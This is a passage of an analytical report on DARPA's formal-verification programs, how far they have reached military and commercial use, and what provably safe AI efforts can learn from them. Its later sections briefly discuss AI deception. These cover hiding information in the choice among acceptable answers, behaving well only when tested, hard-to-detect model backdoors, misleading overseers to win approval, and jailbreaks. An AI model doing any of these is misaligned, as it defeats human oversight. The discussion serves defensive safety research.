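The open tools also depend on closed models. Theo ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude, and Lea's case study used OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Maryland's researchers paid about $1,200 in subscriptions to formalize the seven papers, but the same work would have cost $13,681 at the standard price for software access. A company could make such research much more expensive by changing its subscription terms.

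### Will the tools help to verify software?

The program's stated purpose is pure mathematics. When a bidder asked whether DARPA would consider applications such as software verification in its evaluations, DARPA answered "No." But in the call for proposals, DARPA also hopes for AI that can provably keep a product consistent with documents in ordinary language, including software requirements.

The evidence for this hope is still weak. In an earlier test, language models tuned to prove mathematical theorems did poorly on proofs from software projects, though newer models may do better. Maryland's team also left out much of the material closest to software. One of its seven papers presents an algorithm for learning from data, and Theo formalized only the mathematical facts behind the algorithm. The team lists proofs about algorithms as a limitation of its work.

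Theo's way of testing definitions might be the most useful part for software engineers. The specification "The output never exceeds 5,000" for the truck's speed limiter allows a limiter that always outputs zero. An engineer could expose this gap by asking the AI to prove from the specification that a request for 3,000 produces an output of 3,000, because the attempt would fail. But a person or an AI would have to think of asking for that proof.

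## Which results have reached military systems and commercial products?

DARPA has published many verification tools, and engineers have demonstrated several of them on real vehicles. In June 2025 the Air Force announced that it would try some of them on the software of its MQ-9 Reaper drone. There is much less evidence that anyone uses the tools routinely. Most claims that they do come from DARPA or the Pentagon, and these rarely name both the tool and the system it is used on.

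### Four levels of transition

Official statements about transition are hard to interpret. *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* (Albon, 2025) reported that some tools had reached programs of record, which are systems with their own approved funding, but that adoption was limited. In May 2026, Forrest Shull, a Pentagon official responsible for software, counted more than 20 successful transitions to acquisition programs, but his slides, *Provable Security* (Shull, 2026), don't name any of them. In each case, a contractor might depend on the tool or might only have received a copy.

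It helps to separate four levels:

- **Published tool:** people outside the research team can obtain it, whether or not they use it.
- **Demonstration on a real platform:** engineers run it on an actual vehicle, aircraft or device.
- **Funded pilot:** the organisation that builds or operates a system applies the tool to it, with a budget and a schedule, but may drop it afterwards.
- **Routine operational use:** people rely on it in their daily work after the research money has ended.

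These levels measure adoption, not the strength of the guarantee, so a tool in daily use might prove very little.

### Repairing software without its source code

The military often has only the compiled version of an old program because the source code or build instructions are lost. DARPA's Assured Micropatching (AMP) program developed tools to make small repairs directly to the compiled version. DARPA's *Assured MicroPatching (AMP) Program* (2025) divides the work into finding the faulty part, proposing a patch and verifying it.

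Suppose the Army has lost the source code of the truck's faulty speed limiter, which treats requests of 32,768 and above as negative numbers. A repair might go like this:

1. An analysis tool translates the machine code into a more readable form, and an engineer finds the comparison with 5,000.
2. The engineer replaces one instruction, a signed comparison, with an unsigned one.
3. A verification tool compares the old and new programs. For every request up to 32,767 they must give the same output. For higher requests, the new program must output 5,000.

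This proof would show that the patch fixes the bug and changes nothing else, so the limiter could still contain other mistakes.

DARPA says that such proofs have reduced the time to test and deploy a patched system from months to days. DARPA's *Assured Micropatching*, which describes the program's goals, uses nearly the same sentence but says the time "should be" reduced. Neither document gives a measurement.

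The demonstrations used real machinery. DVIDS's *Assured Micropatching Hackathon* (2023) reports that in June 2023, researchers in a Colorado State University laboratory used a micropatch to stop attempts to exploit a flaw in an engine's software. Assured Information Security's *DARPA Researchers, Students and Industry Partners Demonstrate Micropatching to Secure Legacy Software* describes a second event that November at the headquarters of the engine manufacturer Cummins, where students and engineers tried the tools. Neither account says that Cummins has put a micropatch into an engine it sells.

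The Army's test took place in 2024 on a Polaris MRZR, the type of light vehicle that HRL had used in Assured Autonomy. Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025), in *Correct by Construction for LSCOA*, report that even an attacker who had hacked the vehicle could not make it do anything its operator had not approved. If correct, this is a stronger result than a successful patch, because the defence held after a break-in. But the article doesn't report how the attackers got in, how long they had or what they tried. It is also not an independent account, since one author advises DARPA's director and the other two also work with the agency.

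### Parser tools at NASA and the National Archives

In *Resilient Software Systems Colloquium convenes 300+ leaders*, DARPA (2025) claims that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the National Archives already use its tools, "with proven impact in reducing cyber risks". The claim follows a sentence about two programs, SafeDocs and AMP, but DARPA doesn't say which tools each organisation uses.

The National Archives is more likely to be using SafeDocs, because it has to open huge numbers of electronic documents. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory could be using either SafeDocs or AMP, because DARPA also lists it among AMP's partners. DARPA does not explain how anyone proved the reduction in risk. The claim is the agency's most specific about routine use by a government body, but neither named user is part of the armed services.

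### The Reaper and the other Capstone projects

The Resilient Software Systems Capstone is DARPA's main attempt to get its tools into the military services. According to DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*, DARPA and the services share the cost of the projects, which last about 24 months each. The projects are meant to measure how much more resilient a system becomes and how much money, time and expertise the work takes. HACMS compared vehicles before and after a rebuild but left most of these questions open.

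*DARPA Calls on Industry to Assist With DOD Cybersecurity* (Lopez, 2025) describes a process in which a red team assesses a system's current weaknesses, engineers retrofit the software using formal methods, and a red team attacks the system again. DARPA will put the lessons into a guide for other programs.

The Air Force was the first to volunteer a system, the Reaper, which General Atomics builds. A typical software upgrade on an older weapon system can require 12 to 18 months of testing, according to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025). The tools can derive models of a program's behaviour from its existing code and check those models while engineers are still working on the program. They can also produce evidence for an Authority to Operate or an airworthiness review. If this works, engineers will catch problems before formal testing begins.

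The Air Force chose the Reaper partly because it expected lower technical and cultural barriers with it. That is sensible for a pilot project, but success with the Reaper won't show that the method works in more difficult cases.

The scope may also be narrower than "retrofit" suggests. Oren Edwards, chief engineer of the Air Force division that manages the Reaper, said the tools would analyse past versions of its software, from the user interface to the flight commands. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*, the aim was to show that the tools find flaws better than conventional testing. Old versions suit this comparison because the Air Force presumably has records of what its own tests found, but analysing them does not make drones in service safer without changes to the software those drones run.

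Even then, the benefit might not last long. In July 2026, the Air Force and the Defense Innovation Unit announced a program to replace the MQ-9A, according to Defense Daily's *Degree Of Survivability Key Question For DIU/USAF MMA Program*. The lessons could still carry over to the new aircraft if the Air Force writes them into its contracts.

Less is public about the other projects. The Navy has one, and NASA and the Space Force share another. Mills and colleagues say the Army was considering a whole acquisition line instead of a single vehicle, which would better test whether the tools can be adopted more widely.

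DARPA's Capstone page lists no results from any of the four projects. A 24-month project that started in June 2025 would end around June 2027, and Shull's schedule runs to 2028. His slides list defining or refining the measures of success as a next step, although the Reaper project had been public for almost a year.

### The Accelerator

DARPA also wanted contractors to try the tools on smaller projects. It accepted bids for the Resilient Software Systems Accelerator from September 5 to November 5, 2025, according to DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems (RSS) Accelerator*. The program gives seed money to teams that pair a defense company with a developer of formal methods tools. Each project lasts 18 months and follows the same sequence of attack, repair and second attack.

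DARPA (2025) told bidders that a government team must carry out both assessments, even if a company already had results from its own red team. It also allowed tools from outside DARPA's programs and said that integrating seL4 into a contractor's system would count.

A weakness of the design is that the government team will use the bidder's own tool both to look for flaws at the start and to measure the improvement at the end. If a system has 40 flaws and the tool can detect only 25, engineers could fix those 25 and the tool would find nothing in the final assessment, even though 15 flaws remain. DARPA reduces this problem by including commercial tools in the initial assessment, which also lets it compare formal methods with current practice.

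DARPA expected the projects to begin in December 2025 and the first assessments to take place around March 2026, so the final assessments are unlikely before mid-2027. Shull confirms that DARPA is funding a select group of proposals but doesn't name the companies.

### Who paid for the commercial products?

Defense money has supported commercial verification in several ways, and DARPA sometimes blurs them in its claims. For example, the central result for the seL4 kernel, its correctness proof, predates DARPA's HACMS program by three years. DARPA then paid for much of the work that put the kernel on aircraft, and it now pays Collins Aerospace to make the kernel easier to use. A company that builds a product on seL4 therefore benefits from DARPA's later funding.

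DARPA says the HACMS tools have moved into the defense and commercial industries, but its brochure does not name a company that sells a product containing the seL4 kernel. This omission is weak evidence about how many such products exist, because seL4 is open-source and manufacturers need not tell DARPA that they use it. Collins's RapidEdge drone software had run on seL4 only in simulation, so it had not reached even the demonstration level.

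Other products have different connections to defense funding:

- **Direct funding of research:** the CHERI extensions in Arm's prototype chip came out of DARPA's CRASH program.
- **Payment for a trial:** the NSA's Tokeneer contract gave the SPARK tools publicity and evidence, but it did not pay for the tools themselves.
- **Shared ideas:** the proof for Rockwell Collins's AAMP7 processor used a descendant of a prover from SRI's government work in the 1970s.

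DARPA's most prominent commercial example is Amazon Web Services. Rob McHenry, the agency's deputy director, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Amazon took early technology from HACMS, tested it internally and now depends on it daily to protect data and identify users. Amazon's automatic proofs for its s2n encryption library support the claim of daily use. The magazine quotes only McHenry on the link to HACMS, and he doesn't say whether Amazon adopted particular tools or a general approach.

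McHenry also argued that Amazon, with more than 1.5 million employees, had in effect run the Pentagon's experiment for it. That headcount is a poor comparison because it includes warehouse workers. Amazon also controls its own software, while the Pentagon has to persuade hundreds of contractors to change theirs, often programs that another company wrote decades ago.

### What became of the Assured Autonomy tools?

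Some of the tools are still used in research. NNV and Marabou have both had new versions since the program's planned end in 2022. There is less evidence that the military uses these tools.

In November 2024, DARPA (2024) still listed Assured Autonomy among its current programs that use formal methods. But a later version of the agency's web page on resilient military software omits it from a list of ten programs and includes none of its tools among the open-source ones. Mills and colleagues recommend that the Army use tools from five DARPA programs and help guide four newer ones, but Assured Autonomy is in neither group.

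None of these accounts describes a fielded learned system that relies on the program's tools. The accounts don't cover every system, and a secret one wouldn't appear in them, but DARPA had every reason to publicize such a success. The F-16's Auto GCAS doesn't count, because it entered service three years before Assured Autonomy began and takes over from a human pilot rather than a learned system.

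### Where each case stands

The table includes one older success for comparison. The last two rows rely on DARPA's own statements for the most important claim, the link between a DARPA tool and daily use.

| Level | Date | User | Technology | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published tool | By April 2025 | Anyone | SafeDocs tools for building and analysing parsers | DARPA |
| Published tool | By June 2025 | Anyone | AMP tools for patching compiled programs | DARPA |
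| Published tool | New version in 2026 | Researchers | NNV, for verifying neural networks | Tumlin and colleagues |
| Demonstration | February 2017 | Boeing | HACMS software on the Little Bird | Rockwell Collins |
| Demonstration | After the Little Bird tests | Not named | HACMS tools on satellites and convoy trucks | DARPA |
| Demonstration | June 2023 | Colorado State University | Micropatch for an engine | DVIDS |
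| Demonstration | 2024 | Army | AMP test on the MRZR | Mills and colleagues |
| Funded pilot | Announced June 2025 | Air Force and General Atomics | Formal methods tools on Reaper software | DARPA |
| Funded pilot | Announced June 2025 | Army; Navy; NASA with the Space Force | Not named | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| Funded pilot | Planned start December 2025 | Contractors, not named | Accelerator projects | DARPA |
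| Routine use | By 2001 | US government | Standard Mail Guard, which grew out of LOCK | Smith |
| Routine use, according to DARPA | By June 2025 | Jet Propulsion Laboratory; National Archives | SafeDocs or AMP tools | DARPA |
| Routine use, according to DARPA | By June 2025 | Amazon Web Services | Methods that began in HACMS | Air & Space Forces Magazine |

### Could formal methods remove 80 to 90% of vulnerabilities?

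Mills and colleagues write that DARPA estimates broad use of formal methods could eliminate 80 to 90% of the military's cyber vulnerabilities, but they give no calculation or source. DARPA's brochure and its account of the 2025 colloquium don't include the estimate. According to Aviation Week, Stefanie Tompkins, then DARPA's director, told the aircraft maintenance industry that formal methods could eliminate most of these vulnerabilities.

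It may come from another figure in the brochure, where DARPA says that roughly 80% of the vulnerabilities in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known software flaws, are related to parsing. If verified tools generated every parser, those flaws might disappear. But DARPA doesn't explain how it decided which flaws were "related to parsing", and the catalogue covers publicly reported flaws, not a sample of those in weapons.

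Even if the figure is right, it is a ceiling. Suppose military software has 1,000 flaws, 800 of them in parsers. To remove 80% of the total, engineers would have to replace every parser and leave no flaws in the new ones. To remove 90%, they would also have to eliminate half of the other 200. If they replaced half of the parsers and removed 90% of the flaws in those, the reduction would be

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36,

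or 36%. That would still be a great improvement, but it is less than half of what DARPA is said to estimate.

Removing 80% of the flaws would also not stop 80% of attacks, because an attacker who needs only one way in can use any remaining flaw or a stolen password. Kathleen Fisher, who headed DARPA's Information Innovation Office in 2025, was more careful than her agency's brochure. She told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a skilled, well-funded enemy could probably still break in, but that breaking in would be much harder and defenders would have more time.

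### Why adoption is slow

Fisher blames what she calls "learned helplessness". According to Albon, Fisher says officials assume they can't prevent serious software failures, so they spend billions of dollars on repairs afterwards. Breaking Defense (2025) reports her view that contractors already have the tools they need but are well behind in using them. Her explanation may be partly right, but it doesn't describe a program manager who declines a retrofit that nobody has required or funded.

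Paying for retrofits is an obvious difficulty. Major General Jake Kwon, quoted by Mills and colleagues, says the Army "can ill afford to retrofit" weapons after fielding them and wants formal methods from the start of the requirements process. But much of DARPA's case is that its tools can secure the software the military already has. The Capstone and the Accelerator help pay for a first retrofit on selected systems, but the money for the next system would have to come from a budget that may not have allowed for it.

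Officials reply that the expense is exaggerated. Edwards calls the belief in massive costs a misperception, though he accepts that some investment is necessary. McHenry says extra effort at the start practically eliminates debugging later. Shull says a 2025 Pentagon assessment of one acquisition found benefits for cost, quality and schedule, but he doesn't name the product or give figures. No figures have been published from the pilots yet either, so sceptical managers have little evidence to check.

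Program offices and manufacturers usually design to standard industry controls and search the code for common errors, so a contractor can satisfy the customer without proving anything. One obstacle Shull lists is the lack of clear policy that recognises and rewards formal methods. The Senate Armed Services Committee has ordered the Pentagon to write a strategy for moving DARPA's formal methods into production. Shull's slides present a draft, along with open questions about how the government would describe the requirements for a security upgrade, monitor progress and know whether it had worked.

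One proposed scale has five levels, each with a specific requirement that a contract can include. The right-hand column applies the scale to the truck.

| Level | What the contractor delivers | Example for the speed limiter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A description of the system's architecture, extracted automatically | A diagram of every connection to the limiter |
| 2 | A description of all valid inputs at every interface | Requests are whole numbers from 0 to 65,535 |
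| 3 | A certificate of memory safety | No message can overwrite the limiter's memory |
| 4 | Models and proofs of stated properties | The output never exceeds 5,000 |
| 5 | A full specification, with proofs of security against defined threats | Requests up to 5,000 pass unchanged, higher ones become 5,000, and a named type of attacker can't alter this |

In May 2026, DARPA (2026) asked industry and universities for ideas on graduated levels of formal methods. These levels would let a program start cheaply and give officials something to inspect. They could also let a contractor advertise "formal methods" after delivering only an architecture diagram, so buyers would have to state the level they want.

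Shull says both government and industry lack people with the right skills. DARPA drafted a guide to help bidders plan for formal methods, and asked in its *Request for Information* whether the guide contains enough for those without specific expertise. Newer acquisition rules, which more than 80 programs have adopted, require working software at least once a year, so a proof that takes 18 months to repair would be useless to those programs.

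Bidders for the Accelerator could describe their systems in classified attachments, and DARPA told them it did not expect to receive proprietary information about those systems. These rules protect weapons and trade secrets, but they may also keep the most convincing evidence, such as a before-and-after list of what the red team broke, from ever becoming public. The planned guide will contain lessons others can use, but outsiders may be unable to check the results behind them.

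Security rules also affect the tools. Researchers outside the United States developed many of them, including seL4. DARPA allows such tools in the Accelerator, but bidders must show how they will guard against hidden backdoors and other risks from foreign involvement. For a contractor that has never used formal methods, this requirement is one more reason to keep its existing process.

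## What can programs that seek provably safe AI learn from this record?

Programs that seek provably safe AI can copy the way HACMS confined attackers but not its specifications, because nobody can yet define "no serious harm" for an AI system as exactly as engineers could define what it means for a program to stay within its memory.

AI safety researchers took an early interest in the defense programs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) interviewed Kathleen Fisher about HACMS while she was running it. In February 2026 she became head of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), whose Safeguarded AI program funds work on mathematical guarantees for systems that AI builds or controls.

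### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of powerful AI should have to demonstrate its safety to at least the standard that applies to aircraft and nuclear plants. Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model predicts what will happen if the AI takes a given action.
- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
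- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it won't.

Suppose a large AI model plans trips for the small unmanned truck. The world model would describe the truck, the roads and what people nearby might do. The specification might allow at most a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone on each trip. The truck would drive only if the verifier approved the plan. The AI could remain a black box, because the verifier would check its plans, not its reasoning.

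| Part | What the proposal needs | What the defense programs had |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Every future effect of the AI that matters to the specification | Models of processors, programs and simple vehicle motion |
| Safety specification | Acceptable effects on people and the world | Exact properties of software, messages or a vehicle's position |
| Verifier | A proof, or a limit on the probability of failure | Proof assistants, model checkers and solvers that work on small systems |

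The world model can allow a pedestrian to walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, rather than predict what each person will do, and the verifier can check the plan against every possibility. This makes the model easier to trust, but the verifier might never approve a plan for the truck to drive down a busy street.

Dalrymple and colleagues also show how errors in the model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification for n steps will meet it in reality with a probability of at least

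(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the truck takes ten steps a second and the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each, the guarantee is 96% for an hour's driving (36,000 steps) but only 42% for 24 hours. Someone also has to justify the one-in-a-million figure, which the proof can't do.

### Why harm is harder to specify than memory safety

Suppose a program reserves n bytes of memory, starting at address b. Whenever it uses that block, the address a that it reads or writes must satisfy

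b ≤ a < b + n.

All of these symbols stand for numbers inside the computer, so nobody has to make a judgment about the outside world.

A rule against serious harm needs definitions of "serious", "harm" and "cause". The program's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, suggests a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with what would happen if the AI did nothing. One way to write this is

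P(harm | AI acts) − P(harm | AI does nothing) ≤ δ,

where δ is the extra risk that people are willing to accept. Suppose the truck carries blood to a field hospital, takes a slow route, and a patient dies before it arrives. Without the truck there would have been no blood at all, and the patient would have died anyway. By this measure the truck did no harm, although a faster route would have saved a life. The formula also leaves "harm" undefined.

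Engineers could use a simpler substitute, such as "the truck never touches a person". But a capable planner might find a plan that satisfies this rule but defeats its purpose, for example by driving so aggressively that people jump into a ditch. The speed limiter that always outputs zero is useless, but it does not search for such loopholes. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification may have to be highly accurate when an AI is good at planning.

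One proposal is to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of each learned part. Engineers can then require that "the truck never touches a person" without defining a pedestrian in pixels. To prove it, though, they still need a model of how people appear to the truck's camera. The proof about the taxiing aircraft also relied on a camera model, and it covered only the images that model could produce.

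### Prove narrow properties

Narrow claims seem to have fared better. SRI's engineers proved little about the code of their secure operating system in the 1970s, while HACMS researchers proved narrower properties, which held up against the red team.

Advocates of guaranteed safe AI also have modest early targets. David Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Dalrymple, who then ran Safeguarded AI, said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that his leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between sites such as power grids and water systems.

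The record supports choosing small components more clearly than it supports choosing narrow properties. The seL4 kernel's developers proved full functional correctness, one of the broadest properties a program can have, and they could do this because the kernel is so small.

This record is discouraging for anyone who hopes to verify a large AI model directly. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too big for verification tools to handle usefully.

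### Contain learned parts instead of proving them correct

HACMS researchers confined the red team to the camera's partition without having to prove anything about the Linux system inside it. Runtime assurance applies a similar idea to learned controllers, and Dalrymple and colleagues also want a backup controller for autonomous vehicles.

But containment can't make a harmful output safe if the system is supposed to act on it. The Little Bird's camera was allowed to set the point that the helicopter circled, so a false point changed the route without any break-in. An AI adviser always has this problem, because its advice is useful only if people act on it.

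*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) proposes a defence against an AI that hides messages or harmful effects in acceptable answers. The verifier would prove that an answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information. This works for some mathematical problems, but most practical tasks have many good answers. If 1,024 routes were acceptable, the AI's choice among them could convey 10 bits. Ammann suggests limiting the information a choice can convey where uniqueness is impractical, and accepts that the overall approach is a poor fit for chatbots.

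### Design the code and the proof together

Code is easier to verify when programmers write it with proof in mind. The seL4 developers did this, while BAE's engineers had much more trouble verifying an existing C++ system.

Boeing gave the Little Bird a "cyber-retrofit" instead of rebuilding all of it. As Fisher emphasises, this shows that an old system can become much more secure if engineers put verified software around it.

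Developers of large AI models can similarly either put verified software around a finished model or avoid using the model for critical work. Dalrymple and colleagues describe research in which AI would write ordinary programs that engineers could verify and use in place of neural networks. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such programs would compete with machine learning at the tasks it does best. The defense record so far supports him on perception, because no defense program has replaced a network that recognises pedestrians with provably correct code.

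### Test on a simple platform before a hard one

HACMS researchers tried their tools on a hobby quadcopter before Boeing applied them to a helicopter. This let them fix problems cheaply and gave Boeing's engineers tools already tested in flight. Safeguarded AI is following a similar order, starting with cybersecurity, and plans to move on to systems such as energy networks and medical devices. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invited proposals until July 1, 2026 for the most ambitious security-critical systems that anyone can verify today.

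Evidence from a simple platform may not carry over to a more complex one. The Little Bird needed a different version of seL4 from the quadcopter's, and that version had weaker proofs.

Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a capable AI system might recognise a test and behave well only during the test, a problem the helicopter didn't pose. Success in a simple setting would then be weak evidence of how the system would act once it had more power.

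### Pay an independent team to attack the result

Boeing's engineers thought the original Little Bird was immune to attack until the red team took it over. Outsiders can also find weaknesses in AI that its developers miss. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got around ChatGPT's restrictions within a day of its release, although OpenAI had spent months evaluating it.

The best argument against relying on red teams is that some flaws may be almost impossible to find by attack. Researchers have shown that someone could plant a backdoor in a model that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger, so a red team could search for years and find nothing. The team might be more useful looking for people, machines or weather that the world model leaves out.

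Programs also need to report their attackers' findings accurately. Ammann's 2025 reply claims that HACMS showed formal methods could eliminate "all exploitable bugs", but the HACMS red team called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack". When ARIA announced Fisher's appointment, it described two test pilots flying the Little Bird in 2014 while elite hackers tried to take control. But the flight with attacks took place in February 2017, and engineers had planned the attacks in advance.

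### Budget for proof maintenance

Even a new processor can require new proofs about seL4. AI developers release new models every few months, so a proof about one model could be out of date before anyone finished it.

Proofs can take little work to maintain, as with Amazon's s2n library, where software updates nearly all of them automatically. Ammann also argues that engineers could reuse the world model and specification when they replace the AI. If the verifier checks each of the truck's plans, a new planning model doesn't require a new proof about the truck.

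This moves the maintenance to the world model, which someone has to update when mechanics fit larger tyres or the Army sends the truck to a snowy base. A software team usually knows when it has changed its code, but it isn't automatically told about changes to the truck or its surroundings.

### Find the eventual user early

The Orange Book produced strong security that few customers wanted. Mills and colleagues describe the successes of DARPA's later work with the Army as "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services". Fisher seems to have taken this lesson to ARIA, where she says in *100 days in* (2026) that every program director must now plan who will take over the work when ARIA leaves.

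Safeguarded AI has already had to change its intended customer. The original 2024 plan was to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In the 2026 plan, Ammann concedes that a timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The program now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with secure software.

But a program can also succeed with a user nobody planned for. Fisher gives the example of a DARPA manager who failed to create synthetic blood, realised that the technology might produce vaccines quickly, and funded a small effort at Moderna, which later made mRNA vaccines. HACMS may be another example, if DARPA is right that HACMS influenced Amazon.

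### Can anyone prove safety outside the computer?

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof covers symbols and not the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

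Biology is harder still. Dickson says that to predict exactly how a new virus affects people, scientists would have to simulate a whole human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects to the whole design, because engineers who prove that an AI is safe in a world model must still show that the model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

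Ammann replies that a model can be useful without being exact. If it gives an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature, engineers can rely on that limit without knowing the temperature. She suggests that scientists could rule out a virus without simulating the body, by checking whether any of its proteins can help it enter a human cell. The test would be conservative, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

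Her answer works for questions with a safe limit that scientists know how to calculate. It is less convincing for "harmful DNA" in general, because a gene for a toxin can be dangerous in a bacterium that never enters a human cell. A reader commenting on Dickson's essay makes a fairer case for the proposal, pointing out that it was only for a machine that can't produce certain pathogens. Engineers could specify that exactly with a list of forbidden sequences, though the guarantee wouldn't cover pathogens that aren't on the list.

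Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Users of an online chatbot can't inspect the machine at all. Ammann proposes combining cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system with tamper-resistant hardware. That hardware would become part of the trusted computing base, and Dickson thinks buyers would also need continuous physical inspections.

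Defenders also say that critics demand too much. Ammann doesn't promise complete safety, and she notes that every other approach to AI safety also relies on assumptions about the world. A written model at least lets people examine those assumptions, which is a good reason to write them down, but they may still be false.

### Does cheaper proof change the argument?

HACMS needed a lot of specialist labour. Miyazono (2025) argues in *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following* that AI could soon make up for the shortage of verification specialists. Ammann replied the same year, citing a one-year rise in AI scores from 26% to 63% on miniF2F, a test of mathematical proof. AI has since produced proofs of open research problems.

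ARIA had planned to spend £18 million on specialised AI for its verification tools. But AI was progressing so fast that Dalrymple told the agency general models would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA therefore cancelled that part of the program shortly before applications closed and put the money into the tools.

Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs, but doubted that it would help enough with models and specifications, which he thought were the hardest parts. Ammann partly agrees, and in a 2026 plan expects people to rely more on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proving. The program therefore also funds tools to help people check what a specification allows. Tobias Philipp's experiment supports this concern, since the proofs about his agent's code did not rule out several critical defects.

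Some rules for AI systems are exact enough to benefit from proofs that take less work. Software Engineering Daily (2026) interviewed Byron Cook, who founded Amazon Web Services' automated reasoning group, about using temporal logic to specify what AI agents may do. Temporal logic can express rules about the order of events, such as "the agent never sends a payment before a person approves it". A monitor can enforce this rule whatever the agent's goals are. But the agent could still win approval with a misleading explanation, and a rule against misleading people is much harder to write.

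Amazon also offers a service that translates written policies, such as a company's HR handbook, into formal rules and checks an AI agent's output against them. Nathan Labenz, in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, calls it the strongest approach to guardrails for agents he has seen, but acknowledges that the translation leaves some ambiguity. A proof can show that an answer follows the formal rules even if those rules misstate what the handbook meant.

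### Military purposes and public tools

Defense programs want enough confidence in AI systems to deploy them. Mills and colleagues want assurances that AI will perform as expected on complex battlefields, and DARPA started ANSR partly because safety monitors might interrupt missions too often. Dalrymple and colleagues want to require developers of the most dangerous systems to prove that they are safe before deploying them. People running a program with that aim have to be willing to conclude that nobody should use a system, even if their sponsor has paid for it.

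Safeguarded AI also aims to help businesses adopt AI in areas such as energy and clinical trials, with hoped-for benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year, so its researchers may feel some of the same pressure to say yes.

Some people object to the military connection. One seL4 user complained publicly to the kernel's developers about their DARPA contract because of what the military does with its drones. The usual defence is that everyone benefits from published tools. Anyone can use seL4, and a civilian agency in Britain now builds on what HACMS demonstrated. Safeguarded AI releases its tools as open source or under permissive licences by default.

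This defence is strong for the tools but doesn't fully answer the objection. Software that keeps hackers out of a hospital's equipment can also keep them out of an armed drone, and the sponsor decides which application researchers work on first.

Secrecy creates a separate problem for AI safety, because the public can't act on a classified red-team report the way a general can. Ammann writes that a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it". She suggests that zero-knowledge proofs might help, because they can convince an outsider that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. A company or an army could then show that its system met a specification while keeping the design secret. Outsiders would still need to see the specification to judge whether it ruled out what they feared.
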